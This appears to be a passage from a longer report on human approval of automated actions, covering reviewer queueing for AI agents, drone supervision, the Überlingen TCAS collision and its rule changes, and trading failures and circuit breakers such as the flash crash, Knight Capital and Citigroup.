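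FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of two minutes, the fan-out in the example drops from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4, although the operator works as fast as before. Cummings and Mitchell stressed that even the corrected figure is an upper limit and doesn't predict exactly how many machines a person can handle.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation in which one operator supervised four identical drones on a mission to destroy air defences on a timetable. The drones flew themselves, while the operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, armed and fired their weapons. When they counted waiting time, the estimated capacity fell by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. Under veto, the drones did not have to wait for permission and the operator should have had much less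 to do, but the operator still had to notice which drone needed help, and the estimate fell by 36%.

Operators in the simulation also needed approval to postpone a strike when they were running late. A request was almost certain to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead, but had no chance at the last moment. In an earlier report on this kind of experiment, Cummings and Mitchell (2006) found that operators who could negotiate such delays and also had explicit recommendations from the computer became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. Coordination then competed with supervision for their attention.

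These calculations treat the machines as independent, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) do in related work on robot teams. The same delays do more harm when the machines depend on one another. In the corrected example, each drone performs below standard for three minutes out of every twelve, a quarter of the time. If a manoeuvre needs all four drones at once, and their below-standard periods occur independently, all four meet the standard only about 32% of the time.

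### A queue of approvals

A similar calculation works for approvals. Suppose one reviewer can clear 30 requests an hour and each AI agent sends five an hour. In the queueing formula given earlier, W = 1/(μ − λ), μ is 30 and λ is five times the number of agents. The resulting waits include the review itself, which takes two minutes on average.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average wait for an answer | Average number of requests pending |
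|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17% | 2.4 minutes | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 83% | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 6 | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

With six agents, requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can clear them, but the queue still grows on average because the reviewer loses time whenever no request is waiting and can't make it up when several come at once. Review quality may suffer with fewer agents. Four agents keep the reviewer busy 67% of the time, just under the 70% mark, and a fifth takes the reviewer well past it.

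The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that a single reviewer takes requests in order. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average wait with five agents would fall from 12 minutes to 7, but six agents would still overwhelm the reviewer.

It also assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones are pending. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, there can never be more pending requests than agents, but the agents spend time idle. Six agents that each work for an average of 12 minutes between requests would wait a little over four minutes for an answer, and about 1.6 of them would be idle on average. With twelve agents, about half would be idle, so doubling the team would raise the average number working only from 4.4 to 5.9.

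A team can relieve the reviewer by making fewer requests, adding reviewers or spending less time on each review. Suppose six agents keep working while their requests are pending. If advance authorization covers half of their requests, the average wait for the rest is 4 minutes. If a second reviewer works from the same queue instead, the average wait for all requests is 2 minutes 40 seconds, though the two reviewers may apply different standards. If the original reviewer instead spends half as long on each request, the average wait is 2 minutes.

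Software design partly determines the number of requests. Working closely with an automated planner could create a high workload for one operator overseeing a network of different vehicles. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) therefore tested three rates at which the planner revised its plans.

Management has to agree to change the rule or hire someone, but a reviewer can simply start reading less. A better display can also shorten reviews without making them worse. Either way, a log of response times will show only that the service has improved. (Studies of people who approve the actions of AI coding assistants have since produced more direct evidence of how carefully they look.)

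A veto period limits how long the agents wait but gives the reviewer no more time. Suppose every action goes ahead after five minutes unless the reviewer objects, and the reviewer works through all requests in order, including those for actions already carried out. With four agents, about 43% of actions in this model go ahead before the reviewer has finished checking them, and with five agents about 66% do. A reviewer who skipped expired requests would reach more of the others in time, but nobody would check the skipped ones.

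### Consent against veto

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent and veto directly. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, operators in that experiment and a 2004 follow-up supervised up to four simulated drones. The researchers also tested manual control and varied how reliable the automation was.

Consent worked better than veto. Operators had the best performance scores under consent, rated their situation awareness highest and trusted the system most. When the automation was less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, but it improved when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. Having to approve each action seems to have kept operators involved enough to do better, despite the extra work. With no more than four drones to look after, they may also have had time to consider what they were approving.

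By contrast, in other experiments cited by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, veto improved operators' performance at scheduling and carrying out tasks for several drones, and performance under consent fell dramatically as the workload rose. However, Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias in operators who had only a veto.

Requiring the operator's consent did not prevent automation bias. In Dunlap's 2006 project, combat drones proposed plans, and the operator could accept them, reject them or submit an alternative. The proposals were usually right, and operators came to accept them automatically. At the higher levels of automation, the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets. Dunlap tested up to eight drones per operator but limited the final design to four.

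Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also compared how many machines one person had managed in different studies. Operators generally managed four or five when they had some help with navigation and had to approve mission decisions. The number reached 8 to 12 only in studies with more automation. They linked this increase to the introduction of veto, but their data suggest more specifically that operators could manage more machines because they no longer had to approve routine decisions. In the study with the highest number, one operator managed 12 cruise missiles with fully automatic flight and navigation, but still had to approve mission decisions, which mattered most.

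The comparison is rough because the studies involved different tasks, all in simulators, and the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards. In most cases, experts had simply judged that the operators performed acceptably. A model that accounted for fuel use, missed targets and delays gave lower numbers. In that model, one operator did best with two to four combat drones, and performance dropped markedly beyond about five.

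Cummings, Bruni and colleagues thought that letting a computer act unless the operator vetoes it could work well for shutting down a nuclear reactor close to a critical state but could be dangerous in military command. The difference makes sense because the computer goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond. It should do so with a reactor, because an unnecessary shutdown costs money while a missed one could be a disaster. In military command, it could launch an unnecessary missile strike, which can't be undone.

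Between 2008 and 2013, researchers working for the US Air Force looked for a less rigid arrangement. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) describes the aim as an interface that would let one operator and the automation negotiate decisions, with either able to take the initiative. Most earlier experiments had tested a lone operator with identical machines, although military operators work in teams and were likely to supervise several types of drone.

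## Aircraft collision avoidance, 1993 to 2013

An airliner under radar control needs a controller's approval, called a clearance, to leave its assigned height, except when it is less than a minute from colliding with another aircraft. A computer on board each aircraft then issues a command, which the pilots are supposed to carry out at once and report to the controller afterwards. Aviation authorities made this exception clear only after a collision in which one crew followed the computer and the other followed the controller. That collision is the strongest case for removing a human decision, because the controller's instruction broke the coordination that would have kept the aircraft apart.

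### How TCAS II works

The United States began requiring the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, and Europe followed from 2000. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the second-generation system, TCAS II. Each aircraft carries a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS queries nearby transponders and uses the delay of each reply to measure the other aircraft's distance and its own antenna to measure direction. Every second, it recalculates the time until closest approach.

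At cruising height, the system announces "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds it issues a command called a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilot has five seconds to start the manoeuvre and should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange signals and choose complementary commands, so one crew climbs while the other descends.

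When one aircraft is instructed to climb and the other to descend, a crew that does nothing is less dangerous than one that acts promptly on different advice. As a rough calculation, suppose the two aircraft are level at the same height and have 30 seconds left after the pilots have reacted. If both comply at 1,500 feet per minute, they pass 1,500 feet apart. If one complies and the other stays level, they pass 750 feet apart. If one complies and the other moves in the same direction at the same rate, they collide.

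Two Japan Airlines flights nearly collided over Japan on 31 January 2001 after a controller confused them and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The pilots saw each other just in time. The evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people, but all 677 on the two aircraft survived.

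### The Überlingen collision

Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. One controller was handling all its traffic because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning, and the main telephone lines were off. The controller was moving between two workstations to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own system had detected the conflict, tried to telephone him eleven times.

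To keep the required separation, he needed to move the Tupolev at least 103 seconds before the aircraft met. The BFU reconstructed what happened instead:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is already starting down |
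| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

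The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS commands in a simulator and followed them correctly. They took 23 seconds to tell Zurich that they were doing so, partly because the copilot was returning from the lavatory and partly because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency.

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute when the controller told them to descend, which seemed to settle what they should do. When TCAS commanded a climb, the copilot pointed this out. The instructor, who was in command, answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot raised it again just before the collision, but he had no official duties on that flight and did not insist. The crew had studied TCAS in theory but had not practised using it in a simulator, and according to their airline, the pilots had never faced a real TCAS event.

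The BFU could not establish why the instructor chose to descend. He may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite command. The investigators believed his crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

Both crews would also have survived if both had relied on the controller. He had not told the Boeing's crew to maneuver, and the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, enough to pass safely beneath the Boeing if it had stayed level. Each crew's response would have worked if the other crew had followed the same source of instructions.

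The software could reverse its commands during an encounter, but only under strict conditions meant to prevent it from reversing them too often. One required the aircraft to already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft never met the conditions because both were descending at almost the same rate.

### Two authorities

The rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but put the warning in a mainly technical document. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority. The Tupolev's own manual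 described controllers' instructions and visual lookout as the most important protection against collision, yet also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command.

Consistently following either TCAS or the controller would have helped, but there were good reasons to choose TCAS. It issued commands to both aircraft at the same time, and only after ordinary separation had failed. The controller's screen refreshed every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. ICAO told controllers to stop instructing an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this safeguard worked only if the controller heard the report.

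The pilots could not judge the situation better by looking outside. The aircraft were closing at about 710 knots on a dark night, with nothing nearby to help the crews judge height or distance. Eight seconds before impact, the Tupolev's crew would have seen the Boeing as no wider than a pencil at arm's length. The BFU concluded that a pilot had no better basis for a decision than the TCAS command.

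### Rules, software and autopilots

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO's rule is now much the same. According to OPSGROUP, an association for people who work in flight operations, a pilot must follow a TCAS command unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. The pilot keeps a narrow right to refuse for reasons that TCAS may not take into account.

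The BFU's investigation supported removing human discretion in the cockpit but restoring human oversight on the ground. It recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times. The solo night shift was a case of erosion, because staff had dropped a human check for convenience and nobody had assessed the risk. The new rule for pilots, by contrast, was a deliberate redesign with a stated reason and a stated exception.

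The software changed more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that standards bodies approved a revision in 2008 after EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had identified two problems, one of them in the reversal logic. The revision allowed for pilots who would still disobey the system's commands. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that it covers a "vertical chase", in which one of two aircraft manoeuvres against its own command and they stay close in height, as at Überlingen.

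The other problem was the badly worded command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the reverse. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 pilot who responded by climbing much faster and nearly caused a collision. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, version 7.1 replaced the command with "level off, level off".

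Airbus went further and had the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that the company did this on the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The pilot on these aircraft supervises the manoeuvre instead of flying it, a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" that is several steps up the scale of automation. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of TCAS commands in congested airspace.

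### How often pilots comply

Pilots did not reliably comply with the stricter rule. Fortune (2015) reported a EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action. The figure rose to 36% for follow-up alarms.

A later study used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, scored pilots' responses in two ways. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the command. The lenient method allowed for five seconds of reaction time and for the limits on how sharply an airliner should manoeuvre. Adding up their results for 1,029 commands to climb, descend or level off gives these totals:

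| Response after eight seconds | All commands, strict | All commands, lenient | Climb and descend only, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 31% |
| Weak response | Not scored separately | 31% | 39% |
| Not followed | 24% | 9% | 23% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% | 3% |

The strict results caused alarm. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), overstated the problem when it reported that 34% of aircraft had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the "opposite" responses they investigated were late rather than wrong. In a typical case, an aircraft was climbing or descending fast when the command to level off came, and had not yet done so eight seconds later.

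Crews' responses to climb and descend commands were more worrying. Even by the lenient method, crews followed fewer than a third of these commands properly and made no adequate response to almost a quarter. Compliance did seem to help. In the encounters where the researchers could compare distances, the average vertical separation was 393 feet when crews followed a descend command, 250 feet when they did not respond, and 69 feet in the one case where the crew did the opposite. These three groups included only 15 encounters, too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

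Automatic flying may not solve the whole problem. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of each command's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training helped. An automatic response also raised full compliance overall, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, when an aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude.

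### What made the change defensible

TCAS II commands only vertical manoeuvres and cannot reroute a flight or set the landing order. The controller loses authority over the aircraft for perhaps a minute, until the system announces "clear of conflict" and the pilot returns to the height the controller assigned. An unnecessary manoeuvre usually does little harm. The crews also want the same result, so neither has a reason to cheat.

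All the aircraft also use a common protocol. The FAA lists matching technical standards from American, European and international bodies, which let aircraft from different manufacturers coordinate. Before regulators relied on the logic, MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with the FAA to test it in simulations designed to stress it. The FAA made airlines replace early versions by the end of 1994 to correct a potential safety problem.

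Researchers could also measure failures, though less completely. Radar stations record TCAS commands and what each aircraft did next, so EUROCONTROL could estimate how often pilots complied and find faults in the software. The data show more about how often pilots fail to comply than about how often a command is wrong.

Finally, independent investigators could find out what had gone wrong. Fire and impact had destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the BFU recovered data on both aircraft from a memory chip in the Tupolev's. Under German law, the investigation's sole purpose was to prevent future accidents, and the BFU published criticism of the airline's manuals, the manufacturer, ICAO and Zurich's management.

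Short deadlines are common in other fields, and people often cite them as the reason for removing an approval. The other conditions are harder to meet. Competing organisations seldom share one tested protocol, few fields record every automatic decision and its result, and a company that removes an approval often investigates its own failures. Many tasks also lack a definite point, like "clear of conflict", at which the machine's authority ends and the usual human approval applies again.

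## Electronic trading, 2005 to 2026

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. Some big investors used computer programs that sold stock index futures as prices fell, and their selling drove prices down further. Exchanges fell so far behind with orders that many traders did not know current share prices. From 1988 American exchanges had rules to stop all trading for an hour or more after a large enough fall. These halts give traders time to find out what is happening and change their orders, without requiring anyone to approve individual trades.

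### Regulation NMS and the slow exchange

In the early 2000s many trades on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still needed a person's response. Each stock had a specialist, a dealer on the trading floor who matched buyers with sellers. The specialist's response delayed other people as a sign-off does, although it was not a safety check.

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules that tied the exchanges more closely together. Rule 611 requires each trading venue to have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than a "protected" quotation on another venue. The rule protects a quotation only if it is "immediately and automatically accessible" (SEC, *Regulation NMS*, 2005).

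Suppose one exchange sells a share automatically at $20.01 while a specialist on another offers it at $20.00. If the specialist's price were protected, buyers on the automatic exchange would have to try him first. He might take 15 seconds to reply that the share was gone, and by then the $20.01 offer might be gone too. One slow exchange could hold up buyers on all the others. In its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016), the SEC recalled that automated markets often responded in one second while manual markets took much longer. The SEC had chosen the 2005 wording to exclude manual quotations.

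Supporters of the rule argued that investors who publicly offer the best price should trade before those who offer a worse one, because they would have less reason to make offers that other venues could ignore. An older rule had protected prices for NYSE stocks, but it also covered manual quotations, so fast markets had to wait for slow ones. Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC* reports that the vote was split and that two Republican commissioners called the rule anti-competitive. They thought that brokers' existing duty to get customers a good deal was enough, and that some investors would sensibly give up a penny for a faster or larger trade. Defenders of the trading floor argued that a specialist could find a better price than the one displayed and steady a stock that moved too fast.

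The rule let every other venue ignore prices that depended on a specialist's response. This put the NYSE under heavy pressure to automate, though nobody ordered it to remove that response. In March 2006 the SEC approved the exchange's plan to execute far more orders automatically (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC*, 2006). The SEC later reported that the NYSE's average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25%, though new competitors would probably have taken some of that business without the rule.

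By 2016 the argument was about far shorter delays. The SEC decided that an exchange could deliberately slow orders by less than a thousandth of a second and still have its quotations protected.

On 11 June 2026 the SEC voted to propose repealing Rule 611, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). The vote was unanimous, but Gillison (2026), in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'*, notes that the commission had only three members, all Republicans. Its chair, Paul Atkins, had dissented from the rule in 2005. The SEC now considers the rule costly, complicated and unnecessary. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, objected that repeal would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs and would draw small investors' orders away from public exchanges, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN in *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则*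 (2026). The rule remains in force, but in October an SEC official said that it would probably end in the first quarter of 2027, according to Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*. Neither side is arguing for a return to manual trading, and repeal would give exchanges little reason to slow down.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated jointly. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the agencies' account at length and adds an analysis of individual trades.

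At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect shares it already held. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company could have negotiated a single large sale or had a person manage the order. Instead, it used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so someone had approved the whole sale in advance.

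A volume rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long. They bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures price fell about 3%.

The resale then sped up. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 contracts to their holdings because they were mostly reselling the same contracts. Under the 9% rule, that volume would have justified selling some 2,400 more contracts, twelve times as many as these traders had absorbed. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' conclusion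 that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large orders.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms acting as intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000. At 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In testimony on the crash, the CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, described a drop of 12.75 index points in about half a second.

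That drop triggered an automatic safeguard, which stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange designed it to keep stop orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, from setting off one another. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, as it does each morning. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

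A five-second pause is too short for anyone to investigate a market crash. Most of the new orders probably came from computers or from people who were already watching and ready to buy. The pause more likely helped by interrupting the resale and letting buy orders accumulate until one auction could set a price. This is only one case, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, but the fall ended almost exactly when trading stopped.

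Individual stocks did not have the same protection. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The two agencies found that many trading firms' systems had paused automatically so that staff could assess the risk, and some firms then withdrew from the market. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but their separate pauses removed buyers while sellers could carry on, whereas a market-wide pause would have stopped both.

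Investigators and participants disagreed about how much of the crash to blame on the large seller. The company, Waddell & Reed, replied that its trades made up only about 1% of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. That figure says little about the minutes that mattered. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, argued in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit, since bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed much the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. That makes it less likely that they suddenly changed course and caused the fall, though their ordinary behaviour could still have made it worse. (Military analysts later borrowed the episode for the idea of a "flash war".)

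### Knight Capital, 2012

Six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to set limits in advance and to have systems that block orders exceeding them. The systems must also catch orders that look like mistakes, including duplicates. Every year the broker's chief executive must certify that the broker's controls comply with the rule. Under the rule, a person decides how much risk is acceptable, and a computer checks each order against that decision.

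Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lacked adequate controls of this kind. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains in detail what went wrong.

Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to exchanges, in time for a new NYSE programme that started that morning. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once activated that function. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether the function still worked.

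From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work, although other groups in the company had written procedures for installing software. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

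From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", which could have warned them of the problem. The market opened at 9:30, so they had almost an hour and a half to investigate. However, Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

Over about 45 minutes, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any system that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where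 that code worked. Those servers then activated Power Peg too.

Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others, most of which it did not own. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

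People could not have approved each order by hand, because Knight at times sent the market thousands of orders a second. But a second technician could have checked the installation over several days, when little depended on an immediate answer. The SEC believed a simple double-check of this kind could have prevented the disaster. Knight lacked both the human check it needed before trading started and the automatic one it needed during trading.

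The annual certification had not exposed the gap. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a document stating that the company had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this did not certify that it complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. The SEC accepted that the wording was unintentional and that the signatories believed Knight was complying. Even so, they had only nominally approved the controls that were meant to make human approval of individual orders unnecessary.

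### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London business had more automatic controls than Knight, but it let traders override many of them. On 2 May 2022 a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates conduct in British financial markets, describes what happened next.

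The trader looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of minus one, and the field showed minus 58 million. That looked right for a sale of $58 million, so the trader continued. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A warning box then opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which a trader could not override. Most were "soft blocks", which the trader could override all at once without reading them, and did. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A trading algorithm began to sell the shares in small portions:

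| Stage | Orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across several European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after the warning appeared. A broad index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two British regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

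The long list of warnings gave the trader little help in judging the order. One warning was that the system could not calculate the basket's total value because market data was missing. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's regulator of large financial firms, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find it. In an earlier incident, in November 2020, another trader closed a warning box and later said that traders often saw it because of problems with data and price limits. Approval fatigue develops when warnings are this frequent. But the final confirmation for the basket was short and contained the correct figure, so a shorter list of warnings might not have been enough.

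The trader eventually noticed the mistake in a separate system that tracked the desk's risk. It showed a quickly growing negative exposure of $800 million instead of the expected positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. Comparing a definite expectation with an independent figure worked better than 711 requests to reconsider. The Citigroup team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts. Another monitoring team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

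A hard limit on the basket's total value would have blocked the whole order immediately. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but London adopted one, set at $4 billion, only after the accident. The limit would not have delayed a correctly entered $58 million trade.

Limits don't help much if people can change them without scrutiny. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders made about 985 changes to a limit on another system without the approval that company policy required. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the traders did not know they needed approval. In March 2020, because the pandemic had made prices volatile, staff had also raised the share price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. The FCA found that the old setting would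 have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

Even stopping a faulty system can involve a sign-off. In May 2021 an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending orders for one share at about 600 a second. A software bug had disabled the control that should have caught duplicates. Citigroup's technical staff sought another desk's approval before cancelling the original order, and finished 18 minutes after the exchange noticed the problem. If the rate held, the system generated about 650,000 more orders in that time. Staff must have spent some of the delay finding the cause, but requiring approval for an emergency stop seems unwise when a mistaken stop does little harm.

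### Price bands and market-wide pauses

Limits at each broker cannot stop a crash in which every order is within its sender's limits, so after May 2010 regulators and exchanges added trading pauses for individual stocks. The first version applied when a stock's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reported when the SEC proposed it.

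From 2013, price bands replaced this arrangement. The exchanges calculate a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and prohibit trades too far above or below it, typically more than 5% for a large company. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The bands keep a stray order from trading at an absurd price, and the pause gives people a chance to look for the reason behind a lasting change in price.

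The exchanges also revised the halts they had introduced after 1987. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American stock trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, unless the day is nearly over, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

None of these arrangements involves people in individual trades. People set the thresholds beforehand, when they have time to study past crashes, and can reconsider their orders during a pause. A firm that requires its own sign-off is at a disadvantage while it waits, whereas a market-wide pause makes its competitors wait too.

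Some evidence suggests that the pauses work. The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members had helped to run the system, and there was no comparable market without halts. Prices also kept falling after some of the halts, but this does not necessarily mean the halts failed, because they are meant to make trading more orderly and prices can still fall in response to bad news.

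Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Some of the funds held shares that had also stopped trading, so dealers could not easily work out what the funds were worth and were reluctant to buy them. Pausing each security separately had interrupted a process that depended on many of them trading at once.

China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day of trading under the rule and again three days later. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell quickly once the index approached a threshold, and the two thresholds were so close together that the market had little room to recover between them. The authorities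 suspended the system within a week. The American thresholds are further apart, which may be why the same problem was not obvious in 2020.

The Citigroup error provides unusually direct evidence for pre-trade limits. Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, and a better limit would have stopped all of it. The Knight case shows how quickly losses can grow without such controls. Neither case shows how often limits block legitimate trades, and mistakes that a limit prevents seldom become public.

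### AI agents that trade

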